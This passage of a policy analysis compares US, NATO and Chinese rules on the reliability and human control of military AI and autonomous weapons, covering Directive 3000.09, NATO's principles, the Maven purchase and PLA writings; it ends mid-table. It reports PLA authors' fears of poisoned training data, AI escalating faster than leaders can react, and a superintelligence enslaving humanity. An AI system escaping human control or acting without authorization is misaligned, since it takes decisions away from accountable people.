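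The department counts a homing missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A swarm searching 314 square kilometers of roads and villages would be very unlikely to meet that standard, but one searching a single wood where the aircraft had just seen the tanks take cover might.

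The rule on time and place does not by itself limit the swarm to targets that an operator selected. If the commander confined the swarm to the circle for half an hour, the drones could respect both limits and still attack tanks from a different enemy unit. That attack might not count as an unintended engagement, since the commander presumably regards all the enemy's tanks as targets of the operation. A test that counted only unintended engagements would then record no failure, even though no operator had authorized the attack. The directive would be clearer if it said how long a selection lasts and what ends it.

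A cautious designer would have the drones send back fresh images and wait for a new target selection, or abandon the attack if jamming prevented that. An enemy could defeat such a swarm by scattering and switching on a jammer. A commander willing to risk letting the drones search would need a weapon already approved for autonomous use, because nobody could get approval from three senior officials in the minutes that remain. Just Security adds that if the swarm broke the law of war after the formation dispersed, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

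### Software that chooses targets

In a modern strike, software some distance from the weapon may choose the target, assigning targets to whichever drones are closest. CSIS would bring such software under the directive by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or in the software commanding it.

The best reason for the change is how much damage an error could do. A fault in the software that directs a hundred drones can send all of them to the wrong place, while a fault in one drone's recognizer may cause one wrong attack. Under the present text, a program could test each drone thoroughly under Directive 3000.09 but test the software that commands them only under the department's general procedures for AI.

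CSIS also describes its proposal much more broadly, as covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Only this broader version would include software that ranks targets for an officer, which can contribute to a killing but neither selects nor engages targets by itself. Maven might then need three signatures each time its algorithms changed substantially. That would be an odd result for CSIS, which wants the military to experiment with autonomy faster. The department could avoid it by applying the directive's testing rules to targeting software and requiring the signatures only for software that can order an attack on its own.

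The question has become more pressing because the US military has revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the services find, choose and attack targets. The Pentagon approved the new version in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report, a human operator initiates every action under the existing procedures, while the revision envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision.

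It matters a great deal which steps the AI starts. Few people would object to an AI ordering a second satellite image of a suspected missile launcher. Starting an attack and leaving an officer a few seconds to veto it is very different. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer from the technology company SoftwareSeni, interprets the doctrine to mean that commanders supervise strikes that AI initiates. But a department official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

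Amoussou's account supports the narrower reading, though settling it would require the doctrine's own wording. Under either reading, the directive limits what the doctrine can permit, because joint doctrine on autonomous weapons must comply with the directive. A system that began attacks while an officer watched would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need the senior review unless it was defending troops, bases or vehicles in one of the exempt ways. But the directive does not cover AI that starts only the earlier steps, even though those steps can determine which building an officer is considering when exercising judgment.

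### The overdue update and the Senate's bill

NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim of the update is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The department had not announced a new version by early December. It could have issued one privately, in which case it would have had 30 days to tell the defense committees.

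The delay comes as the department reorganizes around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The people who will write its requirements are therefore starting without knowing which tests their drones will have to pass.

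Members of Congress disagree about how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what it would contain, and told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, expected any AI policy to be out of date within six months. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in the use of force into law.

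On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill for 2027, which would write the directive's review process into statute. Neither a secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board could then change the process on their own authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee also added requirements for covered systems. These systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them, provide ways to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

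This list makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific than the directive does. A reviewer can check whether a drone keeps records or has a way to end its attack. But the list still describes the machine more than the operator. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what the human judgment should consist of, and an operator could have every control on the list and still approve targets without looking at them. The requirement for manual control may also be hard to meet in a weapon that the military wants because it works under jamming.

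The provision most useful for reliability may be the committee's proposed repository of incidents, which would record system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Tests can cover only some of the conditions in which a weapon will fight, and program managers could learn from a shared record where earlier weapons went wrong. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it evidently sees these rules as a way to field more of them.

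The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in the months before the September deadline, and it appears not to have become law by the end of November. The committee's draft called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but the memo Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, still included plans in case Congress did not provide legislation for one.

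## What do NATO's principles add, and who enforces them?

NATO has no counterpart to the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Its 32 members run their own weapons programs, and none needs the alliance's permission to field an autonomous weapon. They share six Principles of Responsible Use, which NATO published in 2021 as "a baseline for Allies". The six are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. All but lawfulness roughly match the five principles the US Defense Department adopted the year before.

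### What NATO changed in the US wording

NATO's reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases", and for testing and assurance of an application's "safety, security, and robustness" within those use cases throughout its life cycle. NATO restored the word "robustness", which the Defense Department's advisers had proposed and the department had replaced with "effectiveness". An ally could still define the use case for the recognizer described earlier as summer reconnaissance and never test it in snow. That would be acceptable only if the ally's troops stopped using the recognizer in winter.

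NATO also wanted testing to include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which are not in the US principle. Certification suits an alliance because it lets one country rely on another's tests. But "and/or" means that a national certificate alone is enough, even if no other ally knows what it required.

NATO's governability principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", a phrase missing from the US version. The phrase covers situations such as an operator having ten minutes to judge 194 flags, as well as the ability to switch a system off. NATO defines "appropriate" no better than the US directive does. Its wording on stopping a system is also looser. The US principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, whereas NATO requires the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", so an ally could argue that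 retraining the software or narrowing its task would be enough.

The principles cover applications that NATO and its members "develop and consider for deployment", so they also apply to software bought from a company. NATO also promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before its own deployments of AI.

### Why allies need each other's systems to be reliable

Suppose one ally flies the drone with the recognizer over the district's roads, and a second ally fires missiles at the locations the first sends. The recognizer flags 194 vehicles, 99 of which are civilian. The missiles could hit every location and pass all of the second ally's reliability tests, yet more than half of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles. To prevent this, the second ally would need to know the recognizer's error rates, how rare military vehicles are on those roads and whether anyone had checked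 the flags.

The second ally could also check the flags with its own recognizer. If it were equally good and the two made their mistakes independently, the vehicles flagged by both would include about 90 of the 100 military ones but only about one of the 9,900 civilian ones, so about 99% would be military. Most of this benefit would disappear if the allies used the same software or trained it on the same images, because both recognizers would wrongly flag the same tractors. Standardizing on one product helps allies share data, but it also makes their recognizers more likely to make the same errors.

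Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, use the term "interoperability risk" for the danger that an AI failure will spread to other systems. Both worked at the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs technology for the alliance, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They propose sorting applications into tiers, based partly on the consequences of an AI error, and using the tier to decide which checks are required. An independent reviewer would usually repeat the verification for the riskier tiers. The development team could skip a required check that did not apply or wasn't feasible, as long as it recorded why. This is practical, but the team making that decision may have a deadline to meet.

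Shared certification could also save allies time. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in late 2024 that if allies aligned their processes, a model certified by one country might not need certification from another. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* reports that Johnson hoped allies would come to trust each other's systems enough to connect them in combined operations. But if one country's tests were lax, a weak model could enter every country that accepted its certification.

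### The Review Board and its unfinished standard

NATO's Data and AI Review Board, which the alliance's defense ministers agreed to create on 13 October 2022, is responsible for the principles within NATO. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board writes toolkits and guidance for the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Project owners there must periodically assess their own work against the principles.

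The board's published functions do not include stopping a project. National governments may take up its advice "on a voluntary basis", and NATO told it not to create "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

The board's first task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO's own bodies would have to follow once it was issued. Work started on 7 February 2023, and Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. NATO appears not to have announced that the standard is finished, and *Encoded Bias* (2026), McDermid's opinion piece for the NATO Association of Canada, still described the certification framework as under development. NATO may be using a version internally, since it keeps some of its tools private. Johnson said the Pentagon and NATO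 had jointly developed a responsible AI toolkit, based on the US one and matched to NATO's principles, but that it was not public.

Allies might not learn how reliable a system is even from a finished standard. NATO planned a "process standard", which specifies the steps developers must take but not how well the product must perform. Such a standard could require developers to test the recognizer in snow and record the results, without specifying whether 297 false alarms were too many. An ally that saw the certificate would know that someone had measured the errors, but would still have to ask for the figures.

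NATO's 2022 autonomy implementation plan applies the six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems. In the public summary, NATO lists the outcomes it wants, such as a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are and "clear pathways" for adopting them in line with the principles. The summary sets no deadlines, describes no tests and, unlike Directive 3000.09, gives program managers no specific requirements to meet.

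The revised strategy of July 2024 put more emphasis on testing AI. It called for assessment templates and an alliance-wide testing system that would use the test centers affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defense start-ups. It also called for "measurable steps" to bring AI into national forces through the alliance's defense planning process.

In the same document, almost three years after committing itself to testing, NATO acknowledged that it needed a better understanding of what skilled testers, safety bodies and certification services were available. The revision also responded to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, and called it "vital" to use such technologies as soon as possible. Two months earlier, NATO adviser Nguyen (2024) had written in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* that the main challenges included AI being "still a black box"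 and the technology outpacing rules and standards.

Researchers are still working on how to apply the principles. NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). McDermid describes another of the organization's papers from that year, which proposes a systematic way to assess AI systems against all six principles. The need for such a proposal suggests that the board may not yet have an agreed method.

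### How NATO assessed Maven

NATO bought an important AI system before any public sign that the certification standard was ready. On 25 March 2025, NCIA completed the purchase of a NATO version of the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which commands NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting among the system's uses. The purchase took six months from the time the requirement was outlined, and NCIA presented it as one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. The price is secret, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

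Rozouvan (2025) reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without a competition. A representative of SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, said that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". That experience has some value as evidence, but how much depends on what the nine countries used Maven for. Years of using it to share maps would be little evidence of the quality of its targeting suggestions. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, not to test it officially alongside the other systems. SHAPE expected to be using it by May, around the time of the exercise.

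NCIA's announcement does not mention the principles, the Review Board or the risk assessment that NATO had promised to make before deploying AI. It says only that commanders will be able to use AI "safely and securely". The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) doesn't mention them either, but it reports substantial testing over the previous year, including in several exercises. By late June 2026 NCIA had confirmed that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's security board accredited it for the alliance's classified network.

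These checks are evidence of care, but they don't establish that Maven is reliable in the sense the principles require. Security accreditation is mainly about protecting information and the network, and a secure system can still suggest the wrong target. NATO did not publish the requirements Maven met, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included an error rate or a way to shut down a faulty function. NATO may well have assessed Maven against the principles in private, since a press release need not list every review.

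A single assessment at purchase would not have been enough anyway, because Maven keeps changing. It can run any AI model, including models from the French company Mistral AI and the US company Meta, and troops can build their own applications on it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports a speech in which Colonel Arnel David, who leads the eight-person team responsible for the system, counted just under 50 new applications and said he expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. If the board's self-assessments cover these applications, the officers who built them may be assessing their own work.

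David also described plans to connect "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the arrangement in the drone and missiles example. NATO's commanders were still learning about the software as it spread. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and that NATO should be careful about how data goes in and comes out.

### Britain, France and the United States

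Britain has gone further than NATO in making particular people responsible for its principles. The Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022, which include reliability but have no separate principle of governability. In 2024 it added detailed rules known as JSP 936. Each of the ministry's organizations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, now has a senior officer for responsible AI, who must submit an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers do not test or certify systems. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work as still "at a formative stage".

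In November 2025 Britain also began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe the pilot in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* and identify a gap in Britain's 2024 procurement model, which favors fielding a basic version quickly and improving it later but does not explicitly cover how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI apply.

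France has national principles too, but its officers have publicly questioned NATO's reliance on Maven. In April 2026 General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands the French 1st Army Corps, announced work on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven", according to C4ISRNET's *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026). By June the French army was testing Arcadia, a command system that Mistral, Thales, Safran and Airbus helped develop. Euronews (2026) quotes General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, asking "whether we should adopt Maven blindly".

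The French concern resembles the rule in NSPM-11 against letting outsiders disable a system that US forces depend on, but for France the outsider could be a US company. Arcadia might also improve reliability by giving the alliance a second system to check the first. How much it helped would depend on how different the two systems were, and both can run Mistral's models.

The United States has moved away from some of the thinking behind NATO's principles. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that Washington has "cast aside many of the concerns" that shaped the alliance's AI strategy. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. ICDS cites NSPM-11 as evidence, although the text of that memorandum calls for robustness, as NATO's principles do. Hegseth's January strategy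 is better evidence because it lets officials waive tests. If they do, a European government can no longer assume that a US weapon has had the testing it would require at home.

### Can principles that bind nobody still work?

EuroDefense Portugal describes NATO's principles as non-binding, which is legally accurate. An ally that fielded an untested recognizer would break a political commitment but face no penalty under the principles. Finabel (2026) found no binding legislation on AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally, although the general law of war still applies.

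Defenders of shared standards reply that the standards can work through contracts. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a military can turn a principle into testable requirements before it asks for bids, then use the contract to specify what the supplier must deliver and prove. They want governments to publish acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. For example, a clause requiring nine in ten of the recognizer's flags to be correct, on roads where one vehicle in a hundred is military, would give a buyer grounds to reject the version described earlier. But they think procurement will have this effect "only if deliberately structured to do so", and they found it hard to establish how governments apply their principles when speeding up purchases.

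The principles also influence investment. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) cites them as the fund's guide to responsible use when backing start-ups. They may have some effect outside the alliance too. Ukraine's Brave1 program, whose online marketplace offers military units over 1,000 products, reportedly reviews technologies for compliance with NATO-compatible standards. Ukraine has published few details of the review, so it's unclear how much evidence of compliance it requires.

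Interoperability gives allies another reason to follow common standards, but it encourages compatibility more directly than reliability. David's team connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. A system's failure to exchange data with Maven is obvious on the first day, but wrong locations may go unnoticed until someone checks them. The principles set no maximum error rate for joining such a network.

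An ally that distrusts another's target data can still refuse to use it for a strike, without permission from the Review Board. The threat of refusal gives the other ally a strong reason to improve its system. But the refusing ally has to know the system's error rates first, and refusing becomes much harder in a battle where the other country's drone is the only one overhead.

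## What do Chinese texts mean by controllable military AI?

As far as researchers have found, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has not published AI principles like those of the US Defense Department or NATO. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) found abundant Chinese research on the subject but no public PLA policy. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania knew of no Chinese parallel to Directive 3000.09 and no public account of how the PLA tests AI weapons. The gap seems to have lasted. In March 2026, Gerald Mako wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* that Beijing still offers "precious little visibility" into its legal reviews of new weapons.

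This silence is weak evidence of what the PLA requires in private. According to Metcalf, the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, so it could have a classified rulebook as strict as the US directive, or none at all. Outsiders can only study how Chinese officials and officers write about control in public.

### Which Chinese texts have authority

State papers have the most authority because only they represent the government as a whole. They include defense white papers and documents that diplomats submit abroad, such as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). But they are written largely for foreign readers and keep to generalities. Metcalf cites a description of them as "more aspirational than actionable".

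PLA textbooks and reference works, including editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* and the PLA's official dictionary, come next because officers train with them. Below them is the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. The Chinese Communist Party vets and distributes it throughout the force, which gives its articles some implicit authority. But its editors sometimes print opposing opinions, so a single article is better evidence of what officers are allowed to say than of what their superiors have decided. Articles in military journals have the least authority, though they are often the most detailed.

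PLA authors also tend to raise problems indirectly. Metcalf explains that only the Party is supposed to recommend policy, so a researcher worried about accountability for autonomous weapons may summarize Western scholars who share the worry. Zhu and Long (2019), who both worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, did something similar in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), a review of a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They presented the book's central question as whether to let machines make life-and-death decisions in battle. By reviewing the book, they could raise that question with Chinese readers without proposing a rule for the PLA.

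### Intelligentized, controllable, reliable

PLA theorists present "intelligentized" war as the latest stage of warfare. In a 2013 strategy textbook's account, armies in "mechanized" war used matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. "Informatized" war added information networks, and intelligentized war adds AI. The Japanese defense researcher Masafumi Iida studied how the PLA sees AI's military impact in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020). He found that PLA writers expect commanders and AI to make decisions together and drones to do most of the fighting, while people move back from the front to set strategy and direct campaigns. People would then exercise control mainly by choosing and directing missions, which is compatible with machines picking their own targets.

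A weapon can be intelligentized without being autonomous. Kania found that Chinese strategists write more often of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" than of "autonomous weapons", and suggested that this puts the focus on how smart a weapon is. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A missile with an advanced seeker could be intelligentized but only semi-autonomous in US terms if an operator had selected its target.

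The word *kekong* combines *ke* ("can") and *kong* ("control") without specifying who has control. It can refer to an operator's control over a machine, the Party's control over the army or a country's control over its supply chain. Suppose the recognizer described earlier ran on a US chip. An officer who could switch it off at will would have control in the first sense, but a procurement official could still call it uncontrollable because the US government might cut off the supply of chips. A version made entirely in China would satisfy the official even if nobody could recall it after launch. The Party might object to either version if a unit used it without proper authorization.

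The phrase "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) often has the supply-chain meaning. China's 2015 National Security Law, for instance, makes this a goal for core information technology and critical infrastructure. A related phrase, *zizhu kekong*, means roughly "independent and controllable". It can mislead foreign readers because *zizhu* means "homegrown" when it describes a chip, but is also the word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon".

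The United States has the same worry about suppliers. In NSPM-11, the White House banned arrangements that would let a company or adversary disable a system that US forces depend on. But it made that ban a separate rule and used "controllable" only to mean that a system can be monitored and corrected, so an American reader may miss the supply-chain meaning of the Chinese word.

The other words in China's diplomatic formula are ambiguous too. Xinhua (2022) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used nearly the same words about military AI in October 2025, but it has also written "secure, reliable, and controllable". The variation probably comes from *anquan*, which means both "safe" and "secure". *Kekao*, "reliable", is the ordinary engineering term, but the Party also uses it to mean politically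 loyal, as when it demands absolutely reliable troops. In a sentence about weapons, it almost certainly has the technical meaning.

### What China told the UN in 2021

In December 2021, China submitted its position paper on military AI to a conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The paper called on countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI technologies. "Manageability" is probably a translation of *kekongxing*, the noun formed from *kekong*.

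The paper's wording on stopping a weapon is in one way stricter than the American principle. It calls for "human suspension at any time", whereas the US governability principle sets no such time requirement and would accept an automatic shutoff. The Pentagon's advisers had considered and rejected a similar rule. Taken literally, the Chinese standard would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link.

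The paper says that weapons "must" be under human control, but it requires only that countries make "efforts" to ensure suspension, which may mean only a pause. It also does not define human control. An officer who approves each target has control, but arguably so does one who chooses an area and launches a swarm into it.

On reliability, China asked countries in the paper to improve their ability to assess AI security, to train operators and to avoid "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. The last request is useful because it addresses the pressure to field weapons before they work. But China did not explain how to tell when a technology is mature, and the paper has no counterpart to the US demand for testing within well-defined uses. China also addressed the whole paper to "countries", without saying what the PLA itself would do.

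### The "unacceptable" weapon

China was more specific in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, to be banned, and acceptable ones, to be regulated. Its diplomats had put forward the underlying definition in April 2018, according to Kania. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
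2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China proposed a treaty, modeled on the existing ban on blinding lasers, that would ban weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The word "all" makes the ban very narrow. A weapon that nobody can stop would remain legal if it tried to tell soldiers from civilians, or if its software stayed fixed after launch. China described its list as open to additions, but if a weapon must have every trait to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban further.

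The treaty that China proposed would not ban an armed drone that attacked whatever the recognizer flagged and could not be called back, even though more than half of its attacks over the district's roads would hit civilian vehicles. The drone would have the first three traits, because it would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop. It would not have the fourth, at least on a literal reading, because it is designed to find military vehicles, even though it does so badly. It would not have the fifth either, because its software does not learn in flight.

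The drone would not count as acceptable either. China wrote that acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control", can be suspended at any time and comply with the law of war. That leaves a large gap between the two categories. If each trait is either present or absent, a lethal weapon can combine the other four in 16 ways. China's ban covers one of these combinations. Its conditions for acceptable weapons exclude the second, third and fourth traits, so they allow one combination, or two if the weapon may learn. At least 13 fall into neither category.

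Mako assumes that China would permit everything outside the ban as long as people have some "appropriate" involvement. That would allow weapons that choose their own targets while a person supervises and can step in. An interpretation more generous to China is that any weapon failing the conditions for acceptability should also be off limits. But China proposed a ban only for weapons with all five traits and wanted each country to decide its own measures for acceptable weapons, so no outside body would enforce this stricter limit.

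Kania adds that the definition describes a weapon that hardly any commander would want. No military seems interested in completely giving up the ability to stop its weapons, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The enemy could also mistrain a weapon that keeps learning in battle. The criticism is strong, but it applies less well to termination, because commanders already accept many munitions that they cannot call back. Kania herself quotes a Chinese missile designer who expected future cruise missiles to have a "fire-and-forget mode" as well as real-time control.

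In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates denied that the definition was narrow and argued that rapid advances could soon produce weapons that operate without human involvement. That is a good reason to take the autonomy trait seriously, but it doesn't explain why a ban should cover such weapons only if they also kill indiscriminately.

China makes a better case against a broad ban. In its 2022 paper, it argued that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that a drone that only gathers intelligence raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is. It also said that autonomy is meant to reduce dependence on people and help weapons adapt and survive on a changing battlefield, which engineers would call robustness. China wanted weapons to have this robustness and also be possible to suspend at any time, but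 it did not explain how a weapon could meet both requirements once jamming had cut it off from its operator.

The UN talks have since moved toward a wider description of these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducts the talks, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September 2026 the group's chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon does not have to be unstoppable or indiscriminate to meet it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript (2026), so China did not block it. But the wider talks ended in November without a firm commitment, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more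 talks* (2026) reported.

China does not seem to have replaced its own definition. Mako found the definition's five criteria unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, offers general principles and does not repeat the criteria. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists no Chinese working paper among the documents for this year's sessions.

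### "Unauthorized actions" in the 2025 white paper

In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control with a short section on military AI. In the English version from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China promises to emphasize development and security equally, to ensure "safe, reliable and controllable" military applications. The text also refers to China advancing "its military intelligence", which looks like a translation of "intelligentization" and does not mean spying.

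The section requires weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The US and NATO principles address a different failure, unintended behavior. If the recognizer sends a missile into a tractor during an approved strike on tanks, nobody intended the result, but the strike was authorized. The swarm that searched for the scattered tanks, by contrast, might destroy enemy tanks that no operator had selected. The Chinese phrase covers the swarm case more clearly than the US wording does.

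The white paper does not specify whose authorization counts. In the PLA, it could be an operator's, a commander's or, ultimately, the Party's. Metcalf considers the Party's demand for absolute control the main influence on the PLA's approach to autonomy. A weapon that acts only when authorized can still be unreliable. For example, a drone might never strike without permission but hit the wrong vehicle every time.

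On reliability, China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism". This is closer to engineering than anything in the 2021 paper, and it suggests that officials see faulty AI as a practical problem for the armed forces. But the statement does not say that such a system exists, and the white paper names no tests or error rates. Its section on military AI also does not mention suspension at any time, but it cites the 2021 position paper with approval, so China has probably not backed away from the idea.

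### What PLA writers worry about

PLA authors have written about AI failures more frankly than China's diplomats have. The articles below date from 2019 to 2021, so they may not reflect PLA views on today's much more capable AI.

The most direct treatment of reliability is a *PLA Daily* article of 7 May 2020 on the hidden dangers of using AI in war. PLA Daily (2020) listed "reliability risk" separately from "autonomy risk". It warned that battlefields are complex and change quickly, and that when several sides deploy AI, their systems may interact in ways that make each more fragile. It also drew the distinction between reliability and robustness, without naming it, by arguing that reliability is more than a design problem because in war it is normal to break into and sabotage an enemy's systems, and algorithms built on large amounts of data remain vulnerable to poisoned data.

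The article described autonomy risk as the weakening or loss of human supervision. On a fully automated battlefield, it said, AI might quickly lock on to targets such as missile silos and aircraft carriers, leaving the other side so little time to respond that both sides would be tempted to strike first. The Pentagon's advisers had expressed a similar fear that machines could escalate a conflict faster than leaders could react.

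The article also explained why states might field AI they know to be unreliable. It described a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares fall behind, so each takes risks it would rather avoid. Both sides would be better off waiting for better tests, but each gains by rushing, whatever the other does. If that is right, two militaries could value reliability equally and still both field unreliable systems.

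Even if both sides cared equally about reliability, each would want its own drones to be robust and would try to make the other's fail. In July 2021 PLA Daily (2021) treated drone and anti-drone operations as two sides of one contest. Its example was the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defenses and troops with drones, and Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

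Other PLA authors approached the subject through ethics. Metcalf summarizes a 2019 journal article by Cai and colleagues, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They asked how to set rules for unmanned vehicles when "the power of choice is decided by the algorithm", and who would be accountable if an intelligentized weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also worried that commercial AI could leak data about PLA personnel, that one side might send only machines against human soldiers, and that a self-improving superintelligence might enslave humanity. In Metcalf's view, each concern implies that AI may act independently or unexpectedly. That reading fits the algorithm's choices and the superintelligence well, but the leaks are a security problem and could happen even if the software worked as its makers intended.

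In 2020 Wu and Qiao warned *PLA Daily* readers of an "ethical black hole" in intelligentized warfare. They thought that fighting through screens could distort soldiers' moral judgment, that quicker wars with fewer losses would be easier to start, and that a side without such weapons might turn to terrorism. Their argument about responsibility is the most relevant to reliability. A smart weapon may "short-circuit" because of a design flaw, a program defect or an operator's error. Designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would then share the blame, which they argued makes it hard to hold any of them to account. A year later China's position paper called for treating humans as the final bearers of responsibility, which rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which of those people should answer for a failure.

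The *PLA Daily* staged a debate in 2021 on whether unmanned forces would play the leading role in future wars. Liang argued that making weapons intelligent was another step in a long history of military improvement, and that machines would eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people would always design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, so "combat control must be manned". Hong wanted humans to keep the "right to fire", and pointed to the many civilians killed by US drones.

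That example does not support Hong's conclusion very well. Human crews controlled those drones and held the right to fire, yet civilians died. The strikes are better evidence for Hong's other argument, that fighting from a distance makes going to war easier and weakens moral restraint. To prevent wrongful strikes, the person with the right to fire also needs good information and enough time to use it.

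The newspaper ended the debate by saying that many questions remained open. Metcalf infers from the clash that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not made up its mind. That is plausible, although a debate column would present two sides even if the leadership were united. In a PLA-funded study that year, Zhang and Yang, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, took a middle position. They judged that the best current weapon combines humans and machines, because it keeps the "safety and stability of human judgment" while gaining the advantages of automation. They cited only publications from outside China.

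### The wording side by side

The texts are most alike on the human role, where all three sides use phrases broad enough to cover both an officer who approves every target and one who supervises a weapon that finds its own targets. They differ more on reliability, which the US and NATO tie to testing within defined uses, while China calls for continual improvement. China's wording on stopping a weapon is the most demanding of the three, but its proposal for banning weapons that cannot be stopped is the narrowest. The table uses China's own English translations and compares US and NATO policies with Chinese positions that the PLA may or may not have turned into orders.

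| | United States | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
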